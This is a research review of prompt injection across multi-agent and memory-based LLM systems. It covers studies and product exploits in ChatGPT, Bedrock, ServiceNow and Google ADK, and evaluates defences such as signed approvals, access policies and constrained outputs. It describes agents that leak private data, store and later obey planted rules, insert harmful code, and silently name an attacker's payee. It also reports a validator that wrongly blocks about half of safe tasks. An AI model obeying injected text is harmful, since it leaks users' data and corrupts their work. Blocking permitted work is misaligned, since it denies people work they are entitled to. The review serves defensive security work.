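Attacks through messages between agents succeeded less often in this study than attacks through tool outputs, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues found the reverse. The attacks differed between routes, so neither study shows whether models generally trust a peer more than a document. The attack most like a poisoned summary, in which a compromised agent puts instructions into its ordinary output, succeeded 36% of the time.

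Paul and Nandy ran every attack on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate of the three. They refined the injected texts to get past the warnings in the agents' prompts but didn't redesign them to beat the four controls, and they acknowledge that adaptive attacks may succeed more often.

The controls were cryptographic signatures on messages, a filter at the boundary of every agent, tool access limited by role, and a monitor for unusual communication between agents. For messages between agents, signatures account for almost all of the improvement, cutting the attack success rate from 31% to 2.8% on their own. The monitor alone cut it to 24%, and the filter and the tool limits left it at 31%.

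Layered controls probably do help, but the 1.2% for messages between agents is too poorly explained to rely on. Paul and Nandy say that signatures work because an injected instruction can't forge one, but an agent that has taken in an injected instruction can still sign its own output. They also credit signatures with stopping only three of the four message attacks. The fourth, in which an agent floods another with text, had succeeded 28% of the time, so if signatures didn't affect it, the average for the four attacks couldn't fall below 7%. The filter should have stopped that attack, since it checks every message for excessive length as well as for instructions, yet it made no difference to the message category. The overall figure of 4.2% doesn't match the results for the four categories either, which average about 3.2% with all controls on.

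Paul and Nandy found that limiting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt they observed to use a forbidden tool, but attacks sent in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. Presumably most of those attacks didn't need a forbidden tool, since a compliance agent can do a lot of harm by approving something it should reject.

### Instructions that spread and instructions that a child inherits

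Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) with first showing that a malicious prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. One compromised agent can pass the prompt to every agent it communicates with. This kind of attack depends on each agent repeating the prompt, so a summary that leaves it out would stop it from spreading further.

Some systems skip the writing step and start a subagent, a new agent that takes on part of a task, with a copy of its parent's memory. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They gave the main agent a rule to read a specific file and report its contents whenever a message contained a keyword. The main agent then created a subagent to tell jokes about history. When the researchers used the keyword in a message to the subagent, it read the file and reported the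 contents, although they had given the rule only to the main agent.

Cai and colleagues describe the general problem with a formal model. Let m(a) be the memory of a parent agent a, and m(b) the memory of its child b. If the software copies everything, then m(b) = m(a). The child then inherits any injected instruction in the parent's memory, as do the child's own children, and so on. Deleting the instruction from the parent later doesn't delete the copies its descendants already have.

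The argument shows that the instruction is present but leaves open whether the child will obey it. In the joke experiment the child did obey, but the rule was harmless and the researchers had given it to the main agent, so the experiment shows inheritance rather than a successful injection from outside. They reproduced the behaviour with models from five other companies but didn't report how often it happened. The risk is greater in OpenClaw because it gives subagents nearly every tool by default, including the command line, so even a child created for a trivial job can be a privileged agent.

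Two other open-source systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role. An injected instruction reaches the subagent only if the parent includes it in what it passes on, so these systems again depend on what the parent writes. Cai and colleagues propose something similar for OpenClaw. The software would label each part of the parent's memory and copy only the parts that the child's role requires. This would have kept the keyword rule from reaching the joke-teller, provided that the software had labelled the rule correctly when it stored it.

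### How well current models resist

Most of the models in these studies are one or two years old, and resistance to injection has improved quickly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The attacks came from an automated system that OpenAI also uses to train its models against injection, so Astra had been trained on similar attacks.

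The security company Gray Swan found higher rates in an outside test. It used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is more useful for many systems, because an outsider who can send 15 emails gets 15 attempts.

The success of an injection depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude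 Opus 5.5 rates that model as similar to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test it covers, but also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI also tested models with messages from other agents. An agent with a browsing task had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board full of instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both nearly always found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

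This is a large improvement, but the messages came from strangers whom the user had never mentioned. OpenAI notes that none of its measurements cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same software. A privileged agent has good reason to ignore a stranger's message board, but reading its partner's summary is its job. Leong's experiment is closer to that situation, since the agents that leaked documents were acting on notes they had saved themselves.

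### A forged approval

Whether the privileged agent obeys matters less if something else has to agree before it can act. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this with four agents:

1. The Supervisor, which is ordinary code with no model in it, passes each task along in a fixed order.
2. The Researcher retrieves a document and summarises it.
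3. The Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task.
4. The Executor carries out approved tasks on a database of 1,000 email records.

The Researcher and the Validator both used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe. Safin and colleagues ran the full set three times with different random seeds, which gave 108 safe and 72 unsafe trials in each condition.

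In one attack, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed another agent had already approved the task. The document included a confidence score and a statement of where the approval came from. The Validator read the Researcher's summary without knowing its source. In a separate test, a compromised routine that approved everything replaced the Validator. Both attacks were run with and without authorization checks on the Executor, and a filter between the Researcher and the Validator was added later.

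| Attack | Authorization checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Reviews bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Forged approval, with filter | On | 0% | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The forged approval never got an unsafe task through, even with the checks off, because the Validator treated the claim as suspicious. That suspicion also led it to reject about half of the safe tasks. The authorization checks don't explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, since they can block a task the Validator has approved but can't reverse a rejection. The confidence intervals for the two figures also overlap (53–66% and 28–70%).

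The forged approval contained a false claim rather than an instruction. It seemed intended to make the Validator approve more actions, but it had the opposite effect. The attack blocked half of the pipeline's useful work, which would suit an outsider who only wants to disrupt the system. A test that counted only unsafe actions would still have given the pipeline a perfect score.

The zero is also weaker evidence than it would be from 72 independent trials, because the three runs used the same 24 unsafe tasks with the model at its most repeatable setting. If each task is counted once, the 95% confidence interval for zero extends to about 14%. Safin and colleagues add that their forged approval was conspicuous and that a more plausible one might get past the Validator.

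### Filtering out the claim

The filter, which Safin and colleagues call the Observer, is one more call to the same model. It removes claims that someone has already reviewed or approved the task, or that further oversight is unnecessary, and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. It can't approve or block anything, and it doesn't judge whether the task is safe.

With the filter on, the Validator blocked 8 of the 108 safe trials, down from 53 without it. It also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe trials, up from none, which raised the rate of bypassed reviews from 0% to 4.2%. The authorization checks stopped all three. Without those checks, the Executor would presumably have carried them out.

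Safin and colleagues think the filter enabled the Validator's review rather than weakening it. The Validator rejected tasks broadly when it could see the forged claim, but once the claim was removed, it considered each task on its merits and sometimes got one wrong. This explanation seems plausible, though three approvals are limited evidence. It also makes "bypassed" a slightly misleading word, because the measure counts any unsafe task that the Validator approves during an attack, whether the outsider deceived it or it made a mistake.

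The filter removed the claims in 97.2% of the attacked trials, and in a separate comparison of 60 clean and 60 attacked retrievals it classified every one correctly. Safin and colleagues warn against expecting the same results elsewhere, because they had told the filter to look for the kind of claim the attack used. An outside attacker who knew about the filter could avoid mentioning approval at all.

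### Why a signature is not a permission

The test with the compromised Validator examines what the Executor does once the Validator has failed completely. The routine that replaced the Validator never called a model, so the bypass rate was 100% by construction and doesn't measure how easily a model can be fooled. The Executor carried out every unsafe task without authorization checks and none with them.

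The first of two checks required a signed token for each approval. The software computes a short code from the approval's contents and a secret key, and attaches it to the approval. The Executor, which also has the key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone has changed the approval, or made one without the key, the codes won't match. Each token also names one task and what that task may access, and works only once, so nobody can save an old approval and use it for something else.

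The second check was a policy program that used the proposed action and the data it would affect to determine whether the action was allowed. The program never read the retrieved document, so the document's text could not directly influence the result.

Safin and colleagues then gave the compromised Validator the secret key and switched the checks on one at a time, with 60 trials in each condition:

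| Checks switched on | Were unsafe tasks carried out? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes, all of them |
| Signed token only | Yes, all of them |
| Policy only | No |
| Both | No |

The token made no difference because the compromised Validator could sign its own false approvals. The Executor's check correctly confirmed that they came from someone with the key, but as Safin and colleagues point out, a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted.

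An outsider might not need to steal the key. If an injected summary persuades an honest Validator to approve an unsafe task, the Validator signs the approval as usual and the token is genuine. The signature proves who approved the task and that nobody altered the approval afterwards, but it can't prove that the Validator had a good reason. This is why the large effect of signatures in Paul and Nandy's system is puzzling.

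Signatures are still useful against an outsider who has neither the key nor control of the Validator. If the outsider writes in a document that the Validator approved the task, that claim has no valid signature, so the Executor can ignore it however convincing it sounds. Safin and colleagues expect tokens to work this way but didn't test it.

An Executor that followed the main version of the policy was bound to take no unsafe actions, because the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to decide which tasks were unsafe. They therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of which actions could affect which data. This list didn't use the labels, but it agreed with them on all 60 tasks and again stopped every unsafe action. However, the same group wrote the list and the tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a correct policy outside the model still works after the reviewer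 has failed, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to write a correct policy for a less predictable set of tasks.

### Mandatory access control

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, propose a more general kind of policy. Their system, SEAgent, applies mandatory access control to agents. On most computers, a file's owner decides who may use it, but under mandatory access control a central policy decides, and individual programs can't override it.

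Before SEAgent runs, someone labels every tool, agent and document database. A tool's labels record, among other things, whether the tool reads or changes something, how sensitive the action is and whether its output is trustworthy. An agent is labelled either trusted or "unfiltered", meaning nobody has verified it. As the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which agent, tool or database has passed information to which. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules and can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

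The paper's main example is a home system with a smart lock. The user installs a third-party search agent whose hidden configuration contains an instruction to get the front door unlocked. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it sends a message to the lock agent, which opens the door. Ji and colleagues carried out this attack in a version of the agent framework AutoGen. They also found that an injected instruction in retrieved content could make a harmless search agent attack in the same way.

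SEAgent blocks the first attack by forbidding any information path from an unfiltered agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents are in between. Even if the lock agent believes the message completely, SEAgent stops it from using the lock because the graph contains a path from the search agent to the lock. The wording of the message makes no difference, which is a major advantage over a filter.

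On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defence and 0% of the time with SEAgent. The success rate with SEAgent was also 0% on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark of injected instructions, where one type of attack succeeded 80% of the time without a defence. Both benchmarks test single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another and relied on case studies like the smart lock.

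The evidence on usefulness has a similar gap. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an ordinary system in a multi-agent test, but Ji and colleagues left out the labels and rules because the tools were only simulated. The result doesn't show how often the rules would block agents with a good reason to work together. In a single-agent test with the rules on, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix the false alarms but also give anyone who can edit Wikipedia a path to those tools.

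### When the action is permitted but the details are wrong

Checks on tools and paths can miss a substituted value, as another of Ji and colleagues' examples shows. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, saying her ID is in a recent message. The agent runs on CaMeL, one of the designs based on the dual LLM pattern. The privileged model correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message, and the quarantined model extracts the attacker's ID instead of the daughter's. The agent follows the plan exactly and gives the attacker access.

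No agent used a forbidden tool or added a step, so a rule that lets the agent grant access would also allow this attack. SEAgent's standard rule could stop it by blocking any path from an untrusted message to a sensitive tool, but the daughter's real ID arrives by the same path, so the rule would also block the owner's legitimate request.

A rule that asks the owner for confirmation is more flexible, provided the owner checks the ID closely. SEAgent also offers to allow the same pattern permanently. If the owner accepts this after one legitimate request, it creates an exception for the whole path, which an attacker's message could use later.

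SEAgent can also check the details of a tool call, such as whether an email is going to an address at a trusted company. This works well when someone knows the acceptable values in advance. The homeowner in the example doesn't supply the daughter's ID, so SEAgent has nothing to check an ID against.

SEAgent's labels don't change while the system is running, so an agent with a trusted label keeps it after reading hostile text. SEAgent can still catch the resulting action if the tool or database that supplied the text has an untrusted label. If that source is labelled wrongly, or no rule covers the path, SEAgent allows the action by default. Ji and colleagues defend fixed labels because they make the system's decisions predictable and easy to audit. That trade-off is reasonable when the operator can list the dangerous paths beforehand and is willing to refuse a few legitimate requests.

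Limiting an agent's permissions helps much less with choices among permitted options. Suppose a shopping agent has permission to buy one toaster for up to $50, and a seller's planted review misleads it into ordering that seller's $45 toaster. The order passes every check. The limits cap the buyer's loss but don't prevent the sale.

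## What have tests of deployed products and stored memory shown?

Researchers have passed injected instructions from one AI model or agent to another in several commercial products, including ChatGPT and ServiceNow. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often. Experiments on stored memory have measured success rates, though the highest come from tasks in which the agent is asked to save what it reads. Documented real-world attacks by outsiders have mostly used easier methods.

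### The browsing model inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT appears to have used something close to a quarantined agent to read web pages. In *HackedGPT* (November 2025), the security company Tenable describes how its researchers inferred this from the product's behaviour. When a user asked about a web address, a second model that called itself SearchGPT opened the page and wrote a reply. ChatGPT then either showed that reply unchanged or used it to write its own answer.

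SearchGPT ignored a preference for emojis that the test user had saved in ChatGPT's memory. Tenable, an outside security company, inferred from this that SearchGPT couldn't see the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. In an earlier advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, Tenable presumed that OpenAI had isolated the model to reduce the risk from injected instructions.

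The isolation kept private data away from SearchGPT, but ChatGPT still read what SearchGPT wrote, which breaks the dual LLM rule against giving a privileged model unfiltered output from a quarantined one. Tenable's researchers put an injected instruction in the comments of their own test blog, then asked ChatGPT to summarise the blog. SearchGPT followed the instruction and ended its reply with new instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed them. Role labels probably couldn't have helped, because the outsider's text was now among ChatGPT's own messages.

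In one demonstration, ChatGPT sent private information about the user to the researchers' server. In another, SearchGPT's reply led ChatGPT to save a new memory, and from then on every reply in every conversation leaked private data. Both demonstrations sent the data out through a link, so they also had to bypass OpenAI's check on links. Fixing that check would have stopped these leaks, but ChatGPT would still have followed instructions from a web page.

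An attacker could also reach people who never mentioned a particular page. Tenable published a site on an obscure subject, and when a user asked ChatGPT about that subject, the instructions on the site took effect. Tenable had already described this route in March 2025 in *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection*, which named ChatGPT 4o with search as the affected product.

### What OpenAI fixed

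Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o and then confirmed several of the attacks on ChatGPT 5. The attack in which SearchGPT passed instructions to ChatGPT worked on ChatGPT 5, but Tenable showed the lasting leak through a saved memory only on ChatGPT 4o.

The best-documented fix concerns a simpler attack, in which clicking a link opened ChatGPT and submitted the attacker's prompt. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI released a first fix to everyone by 30 April 2025, but Tenable found a week later that the problem was still there. In July, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission and improved its link check. Tenable later got past the improved check on ChatGPT 5, which came out in August.

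It is less clear whether OpenAI has fixed the hand-off from SearchGPT. Tenable sent OpenAI the details on 30 December 2024 and had asked for an update six times by mid-March 2025, when its advisory listed no fix. That November, Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* also reported that OpenAI had patched some of them, while others could still be exploited on GPT-5. As of December 2026, the original advisory still describes the memory attack as unpatched, but its timeline stops in March 2025, so it doesn't show whether the attack works on the current product.

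OpenAI has since worked on its models more broadly. In December 2025, it said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It uses an internal model, GPT-Red, to find injection attacks before release, and used it to harden GPT-5.6 Sol (The Hacker News, July 2026). Tenable's demonstrations would probably fail against current models if repeated unchanged, but there appears to be no public retest.

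### A web page in an agent's long-term memory

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied how information passes from one session to the next. It used Amazon Bedrock, a service for developing AI applications, and Amazon's Nova Premier model to build a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips and read websites. When Bedrock's memory feature is on, a model summarises each session when it ends, and the software adds that summary to the user's later sessions.

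In the test, an attacker persuades the user to give the assistant a link to a malicious page. The assistant reads the page and behaves normally for the rest of the session, but the summary includes the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. When the user returns days later to book another trip, the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server without telling the user.

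The default summary template made this easier. It includes an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, which includes the text of any page the assistant has read. It also requires headings for the user's goals and the assistant's actions but lets the model add others. Allowing only those two headings would have left less room for the attacker's text, although a model could still record an injected instruction as one of the user's goals.

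The summary's placement matters even more, because Bedrock inserts it among the system instructions of later sessions, where developers normally put their own directions. The web page's content entered the first session as an untrusted tool result, but in the next session it appeared in the most trusted part of the prompt, with no sign of where it came from. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days, so a single visit to a page could affect an assistant for a year.

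Unit 42 ran the test with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filters, turned off. One of these filters looks for prompt attacks. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on such features, and that Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy protects effectively. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can stop this attack and doesn't consider it a vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

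Amazon's reply is fair, but Unit 42 had not designed the attack to get past the filter, so the test can't show how well Guardrails would stop an adaptive attack. Another suggested protection, checking whether the user's input is safe, might not help much here because the user's input was an ordinary request to read a page. The assistant that read the page also had the tools, so the test is better evidence of what a stored note can carry than of how well a quarantine works.

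### Agents that call on stronger agents

ServiceNow sells software for running a company's internal services, including a set of AI agents called Now Assist. AppOmni, a security company, showed that one of these agents could draw a more powerful one into an attack (The Hacker News, November 2025). The attacker, a user who could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's, wrote an injected instruction in a ticket and waited for an administrator to have an agent categorise the ticket.

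The agent that read the ticket could only read and summarise, so it recruited a second agent with permission to edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to assign a user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

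This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. Here that was the administrator, although the instruction came from someone with far fewer permissions. The first agent didn't need to hide anything in a summary, because the product let it ask other agents for help. By default, ServiceNow put agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other.

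ServiceNow told AppOmni that the product was working as intended, and updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve sensitive actions and putting agents with different jobs into separate teams. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this kind of problem, but both recommendations need only settings that ServiceNow already offers. Separate teams would have prevented this attack even if the first agent had fully obeyed the ticket.

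The public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, had a similar split. Cyber Security News' *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google’s AI Agent* describes a low-privilege agent that responded when members of the public opened issues or proposed code changes, and a high-privilege agent that worked only for trusted maintainers. Researchers at Pillar Security found a way to use one agent against the other. According to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), the flaw could let attackers access credentials and tamper with proposed code changes. Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws after the researchers demonstrated the attack.

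In *I'll Just Call You*, Pillar's account of the Google case, Lisichkin (2026) calls it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. That depends on what counts as an agent, since SearchGPT had already steered ChatGPT inside a live product. The Google system, with one agent for the public and a stronger one for insiders, is unusually close to the design that quarantine is supposed to make safe.

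Unit 42 also tested Bedrock's feature for teams of agents in *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, but with instructions that travelled in the opposite direction. The test used a sample application for managing energy use, in which a supervisor passes requests to three specialist agents. The attacker was a legitimate user of the chatbot and sent the instructions as ordinary messages. The messages reached the specialists through the supervisor or a router, and the specialists revealed their own instructions and the details of their tools. One specialist also filed a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund.

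Guardrails were again off, and Unit 42 confirmed that turning them on stopped every attack in the test. Because the attacker typed directly into the chat, the result has little bearing on whether a summary removes an outsider's instructions. The result does show that a supervisor that forwards whatever it receives gives a specialist little protection from the user.

### Refusing a rule and leaving it on file

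Stored instructions can outlast the session in which an agent rejects them. In their main experiments, Gadgil and colleagues planted a malicious rule in a coding agent's memory files beforehand. In practice, an agent could acquire such a rule if a user copied a configuration file from a public forum. They tested Claude Code and Codex, each with two models, in the workspace of a fictional software engineer.

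The researchers tried three rules for the agent, each in a different file: add code that exposes the user's private login key, install an outdated package with known security flaws, and recommend a particular credit card. In each trial, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending.

| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
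|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

In a second experiment, Gadgil and colleagues ran three sessions in a row on the same files: an ordinary task, an unrelated task, and a task similar to the first. They then checked whether the rule was still there.

| Model | Key rule remained | Package rule remained | Card rule remained |
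|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Opus never exposed the key, but the rule to expose it stayed in the file every time. With the credit card rule, Opus usually told the user that the text looked like a prompt injection and offered to delete it. That is reasonable for an agent working on someone else's files, but it protects later sessions only if the user acts on the warning. If the rule is still there when the user switches to a cheaper model, perhaps after running low on usage, that model may obey it.

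The OpenAI models more often replaced the key rule with a safety rule. GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is misleading because the model left the installation to the user but still accepted the instruction as legitimate, and sometimes moved it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

An instruction can also spread from memory into the agent's work. Haiku exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and in all later sessions. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had left the harmful code in the project, and that Haiku was less suspicious once it had an existing example to follow. Deleting the rule from memory after the first session would have left that code in the project.

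The order of the attacks also mattered. Opus installed the bad package in 70% of trials when the package rule came first, but in none when it had just refused to expose the key. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that recognising one attack makes a model more suspicious of the next. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus still installed the package in 70% of trials after rejecting the credit card rule.

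Each rate comes from ten trials, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. Haiku's rate for the key was 80% in the single-session test and 60% in the first session of the longer test, although the conditions were the same. The three rules were also in different files, so comparing the columns can't establish which kind of goal is most dangerous.

### Following a stored rule in a later session

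*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole path from an outside document to a decision in a new session. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of an expense payment. The agent stores this as a rule, and the researchers then delete the note. In a new session, the user asks for a routine expense summary, and the agent writes a complete summary that names the wrong recipient.

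The benchmark has 288 such cases. In 192, the instruction comes from outside content, and in the other 96 it comes from a collaborator with little authority. The team ran all of them three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, for 3,456 runs in total. The results for outside content were:

| Agent and model | Stored the rule | Followed it later, if stored | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
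| OpenClaw with GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code with GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The paper's headline figures, in the middle column, exclude runs where the agent didn't store the rule. The last column is the product of the two stages' rates, and the agents differ less there. With the same model, Claude Code stored the rule more often than OpenClaw, although it looks clearly safer in the headline figures.

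Most of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. In an average of 55.7% of the runs where the agent had stored the rule, it completed the work with the attacker's choice in it and showed no sign of trouble. A monitor that looked for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would have missed these runs.

These rates are high partly because the user asks the agent in the first session to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers prompt the agent once more if it doesn't store the rule. The user has therefore come close to authorising the rule, even without knowing who wrote it. For each combination of agent and model, the storage rate was also identical for all twelve types of attack, and the total was the same in all three repetitions. Language models rarely behave so uniformly, so the three repetitions may add little independent evidence.

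Smaller experiments in the same paper dropped the second prompt and carried over only the agent's memory. In one, a planted rule promoted a particular product in a ranking. OpenClaw stored the rule in 60% of cases when the product suited the user's request and 30% when it didn't, while Claude Code stored it in 50% and 25%. This supports the idea that models leave out many injected instructions because they are irrelevant, and that an outsider who can guess the user's task is therefore more likely to succeed.

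Stored rules lost their effect slowly. After four unrelated sessions, Claude Code followed the stored rule in 30% of cases with GPT-5, down from 35%, and in 20% with Gemini, down from 25%.

The most recent model in the study, Claude Haiku 5.5, read the planted rule in an image on a web page. It stored the rule in 52.5% of 240 runs and made the attacker's choice in 40%, compared with 2.5% when the image was clean. When the same words appeared as text, it made the attacker's choice in 42.5% of runs. In six of the runs with a malicious image, the agent made the attacker's choice although the check had found no rule in memory. The team suggests that the check missed something or that the image influenced the agent in another way. But the agent also made the attacker's choice in six runs with clean images, so ordinary mistakes could explain the six runs with malicious images.

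### What rewriting does to a memory

Memory systems that rewrite what they store remove many injected instructions. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) planted instructions on web pages, where agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash read them and later carried them in memory. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agents kept their raw history, but only about 3–15% of the time, depending on the method, when they condensed their experience into lessons. The researchers don't consider condensing a real defence, because the instructions that get through can become standing rules.

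The same rewriting can make a false claim more convincing. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied an agent that decides who may access what. In the test, someone falsely mentioned in passing that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned this hearsay into a plain statement of fact in every trial, while a system that stored the original words never did.

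Kwon then gave five models the claim about Alice in different wordings, and they responded mainly to how confident it sounded. When the memory stated the claim flatly, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests, though that figure depends mainly on the mix of requests in the test. When the memory said Alice was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%. Adding a source made little difference for most models, and they trusted an invented official record as much as a claim with no source.

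Labelling the memory as unverified helped only partly. With the two products' rewritten memories, the models still wrongly approved about 37% of requests on average. Telling the models not to trust the memory at all made them refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. The three models that were given a reliable staff directory as a second source to check made no wrong approvals and still approved the legitimate requests.

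The examples are small and artificial, and storing the original words wouldn't stop an outsider who lies confidently. But Yang's and Kwon's results together suggest that rewriting makes an outsider's instructions less likely to survive and the outsider's influence more likely to survive.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover attacks on an agent's memory.

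### Attempts outside the laboratory

Tenable, Unit 42, AppOmni and Pillar were all demonstrating attacks. The clearest evidence of people other than security researchers trying to plant memories comes from Microsoft (2026). It reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to influence what AI assistants remember. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, in fields that included health and finance.

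The prompts were behind buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website add such a button.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The attempts also took a much simpler route than an attack through a poisoned summary. The text reached the assistant as if the user had typed it, so there was no quarantined agent to get past.

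Malicious software can also change memory files directly, without depending on an agent to choose to write anything down. Gadgil and colleagues cite two cases. The security company Snyk reported that criminals had put malicious add-ons in a public registry of agent skills, and that these altered agents' memory files so that the attack would last. Cisco demonstrated that a malicious software package could change Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects, a route Anthropic has since patched.

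This may be why there is so little evidence of outsiders attacking the hand-off between a quarantined agent and a privileged one. A company that wants a recommendation can use a button, and a criminal can publish an add-on. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary error, such as an expense summary that names the wrong company.

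## Do fixed fields and short messages keep instructions out?

A hand-off made up only of yes/no answers, numbers within set limits and choices from a fixed list can't carry an injected instruction. A short free-text message can, although instructions injected this way rarely worked against a recent model in tests. Either way, an outsider can still trick the quarantined agent into giving a wrong answer, and one wrong answer can be enough to cause harm.

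### Restricting what a model can write

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In constrained decoding, the software around the model rules out every token that would break a required format and picks from the rest. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the output will be one of those words even when an outsider fully controls the model.

If the quarantined agent chooses from a list, the developer or the privileged agent must write the options before the untrusted text is read. If the quarantined agent built the list from the headings on a web page, an outsider could put an instruction in a heading, and the software would accept it as a valid choice.

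Many products enforce a looser format. JSON is a common way of writing data as named fields, and most model providers offer a feature that forces a model's output into a JSON form. Suppose an invoice form has one field for whether the invoice is overdue, which accepts only yes or no, one for the amount the customer owes, which accepts only a number, and one for the sender, which accepts any text. The sender field could hold a supplier's name followed by a paragraph of instructions to the agent that pays the bills, and the output would still be valid JSON.

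### Counting the bits

The capacity of a hand-off is the most information it can carry, and it depends on how many different messages the privileged agent could receive. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four, and n bits distinguish 2^n. A choice among k options therefore carries at most

C = log2(k) bits.

An answer chosen from k options carries log2(k) bits when all the options are equally likely, and less when the reader could have guessed the answer. With several answers, the numbers of options multiply, so the bits add. A series of n such answers has k^n possible forms and can carry up to log2(k^n) = n × log2(k) bits.

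| Hand-off | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One category out of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Twenty such categories | 8^20, about 1.15 × 10^18 | 60 bits |
| 100 characters of ordinary keyboard text | 95^100 | About 657 bits |

Sixty bits could encode any 12 lowercase letters. The twenty categories still don't spell out an instruction, because a privileged agent that reads them sees a list of categories and has no reason to decode them into letters. But they let an outsider choose among about a quintillion messages, which is far more control than a single yes or no would give.

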